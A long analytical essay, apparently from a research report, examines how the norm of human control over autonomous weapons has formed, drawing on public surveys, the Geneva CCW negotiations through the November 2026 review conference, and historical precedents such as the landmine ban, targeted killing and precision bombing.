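Accuracy also matters a great deal to the public. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a United Nations operation against insurgents. Most were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but support shifted quickly towards it if it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. The experiment found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition, which weakens the case for Rosert and Sauer's advice to campaigners. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous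 weapons?*, found a similar response to the risk of error in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Some opposition is less flexible, as Horowitz and Maxey (2026) report in *Morally opposed?* that moral conviction is widespread, though some people's views depend on results, especially the protection of civilians.

The newest large survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from planning evacuation routes to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last use was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain. Respondents were more willing to let AI identify targets for air strikes or suggest ways to attack.

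This ranking resembles the position of the officials and companies who insist that a person must approve each strike. But the surveys measured reactions to removing the human, whereas Bode's argument is mainly about humans who remain and have little to do. None of the surveys asked about a person who approves a target after ten seconds based only on the software's label, so they do not show whether the public would accept a review that poor.

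### Soldiers, officials and exposure

Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that veterans and military personnel opposed the weapons more than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with military practice bred acceptance. Good Authority, a political science site, adds that the families of active-duty personnel were more supportive than the personnel themselves.

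The finding is suggestive but old, and it may rest on very few people. Only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so an ordinary national sample of 1,000 would include about five active-duty service members. Most soldiers have never operated an automated missile battery, and some may oppose autonomous weapons because they fear for their jobs. The West Point cadets offer newer evidence of military caution. They were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits, but they worried more about its dangers and were less likely to think it more accurate than people.

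There is even less evidence on officials. *Algorithmic Aversion?* mentions surveys that suggest some aversion among American local officials, but they do not decide which weapons the armed forces buy. None of these studies compares the public with the diplomats who negotiate in Geneva or the defence officials who approve new weapons.

These studies also don't measure exposure to weapons already in service. Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with AI, but mostly civilian AI, and they examined how it related to reliance rather than approval. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who thought AI benefits society were much more supportive of its military uses. The researchers infer that everyday experience of AI shapes views of military AI, but they asked about beliefs rather than experience, and only once. People who like military technology might also be more inclined to think AI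 in general is beneficial.

Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support in their data was between countries rather than among people within the same country, which limits how much a country's own practice could explain. This hardly refutes Bode and Huelss, who never said that practice influences the general public. Most citizens don't know how their navy's guns choose targets. The theory depends on acceptance by the people who design, operate, command and buy the systems, and none of these studies surveyed them on this question.

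### Following operators for five years

A direct test would follow new air defence soldiers over time. An army would send some recruits to highly automated missile batteries and others to units with shoulder-fired missiles, whose gunners find and select their own targets. It would have to assign them at random or according to its staffing needs, because people who choose automated batteries may already like automation. Researchers would question both groups before training, after training and every year for five years.

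The researchers would compare the change in one group with the change in the other. For example, they might ask how acceptable it is to let a system fire at a slow drone without checking the track, on a scale from one to seven. If both groups started at 3.0, and after five years the battery crews averaged 4.6 and the gunners 3.4, the estimated effect of serving with the automated system would be

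(4.6 − 3.0) − (3.4 − 3.0) = 1.2 points.

The numbers are invented. Subtracting the gunners' change removes the effects of growing older, army life in general and current news. The survey after training would help separate what instructors teach from what crews learn on the job. The question concerns a slow drone, so lack of time could not explain a rise in acceptance.

Because a norm is shared, the researchers should also ask what others would think. They could describe two operators who turned out to be wrong, one who overrode the system and one who deferred to it, and ask which of them comrades and superiors would blame more. If automated practice creates a norm of deference, experienced crews should increasingly expect the operator who overrode the system to get the blame. Simulator sessions with an error hidden among hundreds of correct identifications would show whether crews behave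 as they say they should.

Some soldiers would leave during the five years, and those most uncomfortable with the system might leave first. Average acceptance among the remaining crews would then rise even if no one had changed their mind, so the researchers would have to keep questioning soldiers after they left. They would also need many batteries, because soldiers who share an instructor are likely to share his opinions.

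A quicker version would be possible because armies seldom replace all their equipment at once. Researchers could survey every unit before a new system arrives and again two years later, when some units have it and others are still waiting. To look for a norm among states, they would have to repeat the survey in several countries and ask the same questions of the officials who write doctrine and approve purchases.

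## What states have written and said

No researcher has surveyed the officials who write doctrine and approve weapons purchases, but their governments have stated views on human control in directives, draft texts and speeches since 2012. Much of this record is public and dated, so it can help to show whether arguments or weapons shaped the standard for human control. But diplomats choose words to win concessions and keep their options open, and what a government says about control may differ from what its officers think.

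### Two rival phrases

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The campaign group Article 36 began asking for "meaningful human control" the following spring, and several delegations took up that phrase at the first expert meeting in Geneva in 2014.

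The phrases differ in both noun and adjective. A commander can exercise judgment before an attack, when she decides to switch a battery to automatic, whereas control suggests that somebody can steer or stop the weapon afterwards. "Meaningful" implies a minimum, below which control is a formality, while "appropriate" lets the level vary with circumstances, perhaps down to very little. In a 2018 working paper that Bode and colleagues quote, the United States called its phrase flexible and denied that there was any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". Bode and colleagues think the phrase allowed the United States to influence the debate without binding its own weapons programmes.

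The directive also contains an exception that directly affects air defence. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They do not have to review human-supervised weapons that protect bases or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one at a time, provided the weapons do not select people as targets. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept both the phrase and this exception, with some wording changes.

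This standard is close to the narrow norm that the Patriot record suggested, under which governments accept less human control where speed leaves no alternative. Its timing fits the practice-based account, since it came from inside a defence ministry before diplomats had discussed the matter. But it did not emerge silently, because officials drafted it deliberately and published it.

Negotiators have since tried several combinations of the two vocabularies:

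| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| 2013 | Article 36 | "meaningful human control" |
| 2019 | CCW guiding principles | "human-machine interaction" |
| December 2025 | Expert group's draft | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| September 2026 | Expert group's final report | "control and human judgment" |

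Campaigners got the word "control" into the text, but not "meaningful". The Pentagon got "judgment" in and, for a while, a word related to "appropriate". Earlier, the spread of campaigners' vocabulary seemed a fair test of whether they were persuading governments, and by that test they have half succeeded. They still use their full phrase. Stop Killer Robots (2025), as the campaign now calls itself, asked the expert group for "meaningful human control in the use of force", and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the November conference, has "meaningful human control" in its title.

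### What the drafts ask for

In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, under which humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and human-machine interaction should ensure that the use is lawful. The parties did not specify how much time an operator should have or what she should know. Supporters of a ban considered the principles a weak basis for law. The expert group was more specific in its 2023 report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group asked states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and to train operators adequately.

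The group's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), went a good deal further. (The initials are the group's own abbreviation of its name.) Governments had provisionally accepted its wording, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was. Context-appropriate human judgement and control is "needed", and states should ensure it through measures that include these five:

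1. a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
2. limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
3. a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
4. a way to switch the weapon off in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
5. a defined perimeter, with attacks restricted to military objects.

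Nearly all of this falls under what Bode and Watts call the technological and conditional components of control. Later parts of the draft cover human-machine interaction, the component they rank first. Under those parts, states should provide training and understandable interfaces and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The draft doesn't give operators a right to a minimum time to decide or to see the evidence behind a label on their screens.

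The US Army of 2003 could have claimed to satisfy all five measures. Patriot batteries had a chain of command, an assigned area, a limited set of target types and software that did not rewrite its own rules, and crews could switch them off. The Army would have fallen short on the later provisions, because it had not trained crews to expect the software's misclassifications. The draft therefore covers the part of Patriot practice that Hawley criticised most, but only in sentences that use "should".

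Bode found that participants in the talks up to 2021 did not scrutinise the norm emerging from existing weapons. That finding is now dated, because by 2025 negotiators had written automation bias, one of the main problems she describes, into a draft instrument. This scrutiny is limited, however, since a government can accept a general clause about bias much more easily than it can admit that its own crews suffer from it.

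### An argument about word order

As late as October 2025, Liu (2025) wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that key disagreements included how to define the weapons and how to ensure human control, and that the expert group might well fail to reach consensus. The group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment".

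The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of one afternoon's debate, records why delegates cared about the order of the text. Israel's representative thought the old order could lead readers to conclude that people must keep control of a system while it operates. Israel holds that people can also exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate the system. Britain's representative welcomed the change, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that lawful use may require.

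Norway's representative was very sceptical because machines were already taking over tasks that people used to perform, and the new order could push the human further into the background. Pakistan's representative objected that putting "human" before "judgment" but not before "control" might suggest that a machine could control itself.

Pakistan's second objection was stronger. The chair's wording allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the use of the weapon would comply with the law. A government could satisfy the text by making that determination in good faith before the attack, even if it then had no way to restrain the weapon. Bangladesh asked that human involvement not become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria wanted to exclude "nominal or ineffective" involvement. These governments were putting on record nearly the same complaint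 that Bode makes about operators who have a formal role and little else.

One exchange in the debate also shows how existing weapons can limit what a text may require. Ireland had proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Singapore's representative answered with a hypothetical air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when a human probably could not intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, only that somebody be able to act on a judgment at the moment the law calls for it.

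Singapore called its example hypothetical, though many navies own something like it. It argued that more control would be impossible in such a case, which is different from arguing that less control is right. A government that thought a reduced human role was proper in general would not have needed to use the hardest case. But Singapore used that case to oppose a sentence that would have covered every autonomous weapon, including slow ones.

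The ICRC used existing practice for the opposite purpose. It told the group that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects. It added that the measures in the draft "reflect existing military practice in the use of any weapon", including autonomous ones, and that states should therefore treat them as compulsory. This argument grafts the new rule onto military practice rather than onto an older prohibition. A rule that gains support this way will tend to require roughly what armed forces already do.

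The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, keeping the chair's word order. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey's representative stated for the record before the adoption that references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant human control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's representative complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama's regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

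### Weapons already in service

Bode and colleagues compared how China, Russia and the United States behaved in the talks up to early 2023. They found that all three took positions that would leave their existing weapons unaffected, but did so in different ways.

Russia argued that autonomous weapons are a future technology and that the debate should exclude existing systems, however automated. But its experts repeatedly cited experience with existing systems to show that autonomy makes weapons more precise. The United States presented the Phalanx and Aegis as models of appropriate human-machine interaction. However, Aegis was the system aboard the USS *Vincennes* when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although crew error played a larger part than any fault in the system.

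China supported a ban but defined the weapons it would cover very narrowly. Under its 2018 position paper, a weapon would be covered only if it was lethal, acted without human intervention for its whole task, could not be stopped once started, killed regardless of conditions and targets, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. No army has an obvious use for a weapon it cannot stop, so a ban on these terms would not have affected any weapon in service, and probably not any on order.

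Bode found reactions to existing practice in the talks that included distancing, shown by Russia and China, and positive acknowledgement, shown by the United States. Her description fits these three governments well for the years she studied, but it fits the texts of 2025 and 2026 less well, because the expert group followed none of the three. The group's December draft covers any combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In September the chair recorded that capability determines whether a weapon is covered. The chair also recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function, which could have excluded weapons designed for defence.

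The draft definition and the chair's reading of it would sort familiar systems as follows:

| System | Can it select and attack without a person? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx or Patriot | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, even if the crew keeps it in manual |
| Harpy | Yes, within an area the operator chose | Yes, since setting the parameters does not exempt it |
| Loitering munition that needs approval for each strike | No | No, though a change of software could bring it in |
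| Missile that chooses among vehicles in a formation an officer has picked out | Only within that formation | No |
| Maven Smart System | No, it does not fire | No |

If negotiators considered existing practice proper, they would be expected to exempt air defence, and so far they have not. This evidence against the practice-based account is weaker than it looks. The December draft left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. Turkey recorded its understanding that one of the agreed paragraphs does not preclude autonomous functions, including those for self-protection, within limits a human has authorised. Covering air defence would also require little change if most batteries already meet the accompanying measures. The landmine negotiators applied a new standard to old weapons, and armies had to destroy their stocks, but nothing in the Geneva draft would oblige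 a navy to give up its Phalanx guns.

The omission in the last row of the table is more serious. When an officer approves a strike from a list that software has drawn up, a human has intervened, so the strike falls outside the definition even if the review takes 20 seconds. Governments may not have meant to approve of such reviews by leaving them out, because the parties had asked the group to deal with autonomous weapons, and software that never fires is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. Still, a treaty built on this definition would not cover the hasty approvals of strikes in Gaza that officers described to Abraham.

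At the preparatory meeting in September, the American representative suggested that states voluntarily exchange accounts of their practice, which would "directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". India's ambassador also wanted governments to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. If other states take up the idea, military practice will help to define human control through formal diplomatic discussion. Bode would then be right that practice supplies the content of the norm, but the process would no longer be silent or unintended.

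### The review conference of November 2026

The parties' five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand that states begin negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

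Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how this proposal was scaled back. He writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and draws partly on closed meetings and corridor conversations. He reports that by Thursday evening opponents had put alternatives beside every operative word, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument" for "protocol". On Friday, he writes, a "framework protocol" appeared that hardly anyone could explain. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported the same day that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

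The majority gave up the protocol in stages overnight. At about 2 a.m., the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., the conference had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target.

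The parties left open whether the instrument will be binding, whether it will prohibit anything, and how much human control it will require. Since they decide by consensus, any one of the 128 can block a binding instrument or any prohibition in it. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty.

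Russia resisted most openly. It blocked the agenda on the first day, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The American role is less clear. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a Swiss news report that the United States was among those opposing a mandate for a binding ban. The two countries share the blame equally in Løvold's headline, but the specific objections he describes from the last night are Russian. AFP, in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), describes a more general reluctance among countries that have the technology.

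Neither country was defending attacks without human control. In September Russia's representative had called human control an important element in ensuring that these weapons comply with the law, but then said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Russia took the same position in 2021, according to Bode and colleagues. It accepts the campaigners' term but lets its own armed forces decide what it means, which is how Bloomfield's creative resisters behave. This also fits the practice-based account, because a government that decides for itself what control requires will most likely choose the procedures its crews already follow.

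### Ninety-eight states and no cascade

Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ninety-eight is 51 per cent of the UN's 193 members, well above the roughly one third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. Yet the conference ended with less than the majority had asked for at the start.

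Part of the explanation is that Finnemore and Sikkink count states that have accepted a norm, while the campaign counted states that favour a treaty. That treaty has no text yet, and the 98 states may well disagree about what it should contain. The number of supporters also depends heavily on what states are asked to support. In 2025, by Stop Killer Robots' count, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution that committed them to little. It asked the CCW's members to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation".

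A narrower count, of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, is more revealing because it was repeated over time. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) put the number at 42 in September 2025. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, counted just over 40 at the start of the March 2026 session and over 70 at its end, after a group of African states had joined. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) still put the figure at over 70, of which 66 were parties to the CCW. Support therefore rose sharply in one week, when a bloc joined together, and then barely changed for five months, whereas in a cascade one would expect each group of new supporters to lead others to join.

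The voting rule explains much of the rest. About nine in ten of the supporters in August were parties to the CCW. If the same was true of the 98, they included about 88 of the 128 parties, and a two-thirds majority would have needed 86. The supporters might therefore have narrowly won negotiations in a vote, but the consensus rule meant they also needed Russia's agreement.

On one reading, the failure is due to the missing military powers, which are critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Their absence also helps to explain why the supporters have not left. At the September meeting, South Africa, which wanted negotiations, and South Korea both warned against moving the subject to another forum. South Korea stressed that the process needs to include all the major states.

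But the great powers cannot stop 98 states from writing a treaty without them. Bode and colleagues recall that a majority of UN members signed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed state did. They suggest two routes for autonomous weapons: a separate conference or the General Assembly, where a two-thirds vote can be enough. Until November, supporters of a treaty had a reason to wait, because the review conference could still have opened negotiations and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was hoping for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. Løvold now expects the states that are serious about binding rules to look elsewhere.

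Military practice is a doubtful explanation for the failure. It does not explain which side each state took, since New Zealand's frigates carry the Phalanx and Belgium's have carried the Goalkeeper, yet both countries sponsored the proposal to negotiate. If decades of air defence had already fixed the meaning of human control at a level that Russian and American crews meet, a binding text would require little change from either country, and it is not obvious why they would resist it so hard. Their resistance suggests they fear that the words could come to mean more, at least for weapons they have yet to build. Alternatively, they may dislike new legal limits whatever these contain. Russia's representative said in September that he saw no convincing argument for any.

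Practice better explains what the supporters ask for. Norway and Pakistan were among the firmest defenders of human control in the September debate, but the wording they favoured expressly ruled out any need for constant direct control. They wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgments. Neither asked for a minimum time to decide, or for the kind of understanding of the software that Bode and Watts consider essential. The air defence battery, whose supervisor has little time to use a veto, could satisfy most of the proposed wording, including wording that Singapore and Israel thought too strict.

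Still, Norway and Pakistan may have asked for less than they wanted, because any delegation could block the result. Campaigners have persuaded nearly every government to say that people must exercise control, but not yet to say what a person at a console must be able to do. If the 98 states drafted a treaty by themselves, opponents could not weaken it, and any gaps in what it required of their own air defence crews would reflect their own choice.

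## Comparison with earlier weapons and methods

A treaty can change what armies do even if the great powers refuse to sign it. In 1997 a coalition led by small and medium-sized states banned anti-personnel mines without China, Russia or the United States, although armies had used mines for more than a century. The ban suggests that argument can overturn an old practice. Targeted killing by drone, however, is a precedent that supports practice theorists. A study of American bombing gives them another, though it might not support them in the way they expect.

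### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes close. Campaigners founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 to seek a complete ban, but talks in the CCW, which decides by consensus, produced only modest limits. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada bypassed the CCW. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 governments in Ottawa and ended the meeting by inviting them back in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed. They agreed never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear their minefields within ten.

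Ninety-four countries have since finished destroying their stocks of mines, more than 55 million in all, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Global Rift adds that for years even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using mines. Their restraint is harder to interpret because they may have had little need for minefields.

Even if a century of use had made mines seem proper, campaigners reversed that view in about five years, at least among the governments that signed the ban treaty. This limits what can be inferred from how long air defence systems have been in use. Bode and Huelss never claimed that established practices cannot change.

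Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the treaty bans mines that the victim sets off. Soldiers may still lay mines against vehicles, or explode a charge by remote control when they see an enemy. The ban therefore depends partly on who triggers the explosion. Bode suggests that the debates about mines and cluster munitions were really about a lack of immediate human control over particular uses of force. This describes the weapon better than it describes the campaign, which succeeded mainly by showing what mines did to civilians. The treaty is still a precedent for banning force that no soldier triggers.

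### Five withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia recommended leaving the mine treaty, arguing that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated" (ABC News, *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*). The three Baltic states left that December, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. These are the first withdrawals from the treaty to take effect, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearance charity MAG. Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. The campaign's annual report found that both Ukraine and Russia had been using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

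Both theories have trouble explaining these exits, which came after Russia invaded Ukraine. All five states had belonged to the treaty for more than a decade. Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression* says that Poland had dismantled its whole stockpile by 2016. Finland had not been training its conscripts to use anti-personnel mines, and Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports plans to resume in 2026. If people come to take campaigners' norms for granted, these governments should hardly have considered leaving. Years of soldiering without mines should also have made doing without them seem normal, if routine makes norms.

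The way the five states left the mine ban treaty is better evidence that the norm still exists. They gave formal notice, waited six months and explained their reasons. Their ministers argued that their countries were in danger, not that mines were ordinary weapons that should never have been banned. People do not usually go to this trouble when they drop a mere habit. The exits have also not set off a wider retreat so far. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 member states before the withdrawals, and there were 162 in November 2026, after five had left and Lebanon had joined.

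Casualties from mines and other leftover explosives reached 6,929 in 2025, the most in five years, but withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty did not cause this. Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty, account for about half of the total.

Governments seem to follow the norm when they feel fairly safe and to stop following it when they fear invasion. If so, a norm of human control would be hard to uphold in air defence from the start, because threatened states would be especially reluctant to restrict their air defences.

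### Cluster munitions and blinding lasers

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act much like mines. American aircraft dropped some 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and many armies stocked the weapon. After CCW members failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, alongside a coalition of campaigners. The governments adopted a treaty in 2008 that bans cluster munitions and requires members to destroy their stocks.

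This is a second case of campaigners overturning a common practice, but it is not fully independent of the first. Largely the same governments and campaigners were involved, and they copied a method that had already worked. The two cases are therefore weaker evidence than two independent successes would be.

The cluster munition treaty is also under strain. Lithuania left it in March 2025, the first state to do so. The United States, which never joined, began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports rising civilian casualties and calls on the treaty's 124 member countries to respond together. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) also describes new threats of states buying and spreading the weapon.

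States banned blinding lasers, by contrast, before any army had fielded them widely. Several countries were developing lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the Swedish government pressed for a ban, and in October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same month.

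Negotiators of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons had almost no military practice to overturn, and they left established uses of lasers alone. Armies were already using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that such lasers cause incidentally.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have good reason to cite this success if the weapons they fear are still to come. But if Bode is right that air defence has already shaped the standard, the success is the wrong precedent, and a closer parallel is the range-finders, which the negotiators exempted because armies already relied on them.

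### Targeted killing by drone

A state carries out a *targeted killing* when it deliberately kills a person it has selected in advance and does not hold in custody. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most governments publicly condemned the practice, and those that did it rarely admitted it. The United States was among the critics, and in July 2001 its ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, publicly opposed Israel's killing of Palestinian militants. Within a few years the United States was using drones to kill suspected terrorists in Yemen and Pakistan.

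The United Nations Charter generally forbids states from using force in another state's territory without that state's consent. The main exception a state can invoke on its own is self-defence against an armed attack. Bode writes that the United States and Israel broadened this exception by reinterpreting three of its conditions.

*Attribution* concerns who is responsible for the attack. On a strict reading, a victim state may strike back in another country only if that country's government was behind the attack. Under the "unwilling or unable" formula, a state may also attack an armed group in a country that has neither attacked it nor agreed to the strike, if the government there is unwilling or unable to stop the group. The United States used these words in a September 2014 letter to the UN to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria.

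Lawyers who accept force before an attack has happened usually require that the attack be *imminent*, meaning about to begin. American officials argued that the leaders of a group that continually plans attacks always pose an imminent threat, even if nobody knows of a particular plot.

*Necessity* requires that nothing short of force would work. This requirement is easier to meet if the suspect lives in a remote valley where police cannot arrest him.

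A government that accepts all three readings can lawfully kill a man in a country it is at peace with, months before any attack he might organise. The older readings required that country's consent or involvement, as well as evidence of a particular attack.

Drone strikes give practice theorists some support, because much of the conduct came before its public defence. The strikes in Pakistan began in 2004, and American officials refused for years to confirm them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, Bode and Huelss (2021) argue that access to drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states. A drone can watch a house for days without putting a pilot at risk, which removed one practical reason for restraint. Other scholars think politics drove the change, and Bode answers that politics and technology cannot be separated. But she also says that drones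 had been available for some time before 2001 and that the September 11 attacks removed some of the social constraints on using them. Without the attacks, drones might have remained surveillance aircraft.

Officials, however, argued openly for the new standard on targeted killing in speeches, in letters to the Security Council and in court. Bode herself calls these practices "largely deliberative". In 2006, after a public case, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that targeted killings were neither always lawful nor always unlawful. When American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, said that justice had been done. Governments that argue for a new reading of the law in this way behave much like norm entrepreneurs, except that they want a more permissive standard.

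It is also unclear how widely the new standard has spread. Bode names eight states that seem to practise targeted killing regularly, mainly the United States and Israel. In 2023 she thought the norm against assassinating other states' leaders and senior officials was largely intact, and cited the outcry when the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020. Her judgment may be out of date, because Israel killed several of Iran's most senior commanders at the start of its air campaign in June 2025.

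The case bears only indirectly on human control, because it concerns when a state may use force, whereas the dispute about air defence concerns who or what decides to use it. In a typical drone strike, people choose the target and may watch him for hours, so they have far more control over the attack than a Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide. The precedent supports the claim that technology can help loosen a norm, but not that this happens without anyone arguing for it.

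### Precision bombing

Goddard and Larkin (2023) argue in *‘The most humane of all weapons’* that the American air force's commitment to precision came first and established the norm of discrimination, under which armed forces must not intentionally attack civilians. The usual account has the opposite order, in which the public gradually came to reject attacks on civilians and the air force responded by learning to bomb more accurately.

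Researchers coded the moral arguments in 79 pieces from the New York Times and law journals published between 1922 and 1935, and also drew on speeches, lectures and archives. From 1925 to 1935, writers were divided almost equally over bombing civilians. Army and Navy officers, who did not want a rival service, said it was barbaric. Many airpower enthusiasts, led by the American air commander Billy Mitchell, replied that terrorising civilians was the humane choice because it would end wars quickly and avoid another four years in the trenches. The air service's school taught this view in a 1926 textbook.

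The enthusiasts' superiors, however, had decided that airpower must support the army on the ground. Instructors at the school proposed to do this by destroying the enemy's railways, power stations and key factories, which required accurate bombing. The Norden bombsight, which the Navy had developed for attacking ships, and the new B-17 bomber seemed to make this possible. By 1934 precision was central to the school's teaching, and its officers had adopted their critics' moral language. General Henry Arnold eventually called the bomber "the most humane of all weapons".

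Some American airmen sincerely objected to bombing civilians on moral grounds, while others cared only about effectiveness. Major Harold George testified in 1934 that military targets were better because hitting them produced better results, not because attacking civilians might violate "some precept of humanity". Goddard and Larkin consider the motives less important than the effect, which was that hardly any American airman still defended terror bombing in principle.

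The norm also had some influence on behaviour. In the Second World War, American commanders objected to British attacks on whole cities, even in private letters. They kept sending bombers by day so that crews could see their targets, despite heavy losses. In one raid on Schweinfurt, German defences shot down or damaged 198 of 291 bombers. The commanders' willingness to accept such losses suggests that they did not talk about precision only for publicity, though many of them also believed that it would win the war faster.

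Practice had therefore produced a stricter standard than the one the air service taught in 1926. Bode's theory allows for this, but her examples seldom show it. Yet American and British bombing killed some 600,000 people in Germany, and American bombers killed about 100,000 in Tokyo in a single night. Goddard and Larkin explain this by a change in the meaning of discrimination, which came to depend much more on whether the crew had followed a procedure for aiming at a military target than on how many civilians died. One commander calculated that he would need over 1,000 bombs to hit a set of canal locks nine times. The raid would still have counted as precise even though more than 99% of the bombs would have missed.

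The evidence that doctrine came first is good but not conclusive. Goddard and Larkin date the end of the debate to the early 1930s in one place and to about 1935 in another, which makes the order of events harder to check. The school's 1934 text also warned that bombing cities would provoke the "wrath of world opinion". If officers already feared the public's judgment, the norm was influencing them while they wrote the doctrine. The doctrine and the norm probably strengthened each other. The public's distaste gave officers a reason to describe their plans as precise, and the doctrine gave the norm a powerful organisation to defend it.

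As with targeted killing, people argued openly for the new standard. The officers testified to commissions, lectured and talked to reporters. The norm's content came from practice, but establishing it also took persuasion.

### From one weapon to a way of using many

Air defence differs from these cases in ways that affect what argument can achieve:

| Case | Common before the dispute? | Defended in public? | Can outsiders see what armies do? |
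|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | Yes | Mostly, from stocks and minefields |
| Cluster munitions | Yes | Yes | Mostly, from stocks and unexploded bomblets |
| Blinding lasers | No | Briefly | Mostly, from weapons on sale and eye injuries |
| Targeted killing | No | Yes, after years of secrecy | Partly |
| Precision bombing | No | Yes | The damage, but not the aim |
| Small human role in air defence | Yes | Hardly, before 2012 | Very little |

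Only the last row describes a practice that is common, rarely defended in public and hard to observe. A silent norm is more plausible there than in the other cases, where secrecy ended or never existed. But the practice-based account has no clear historical precedent, because each case in which practice helped to make a norm also involved much open argument.

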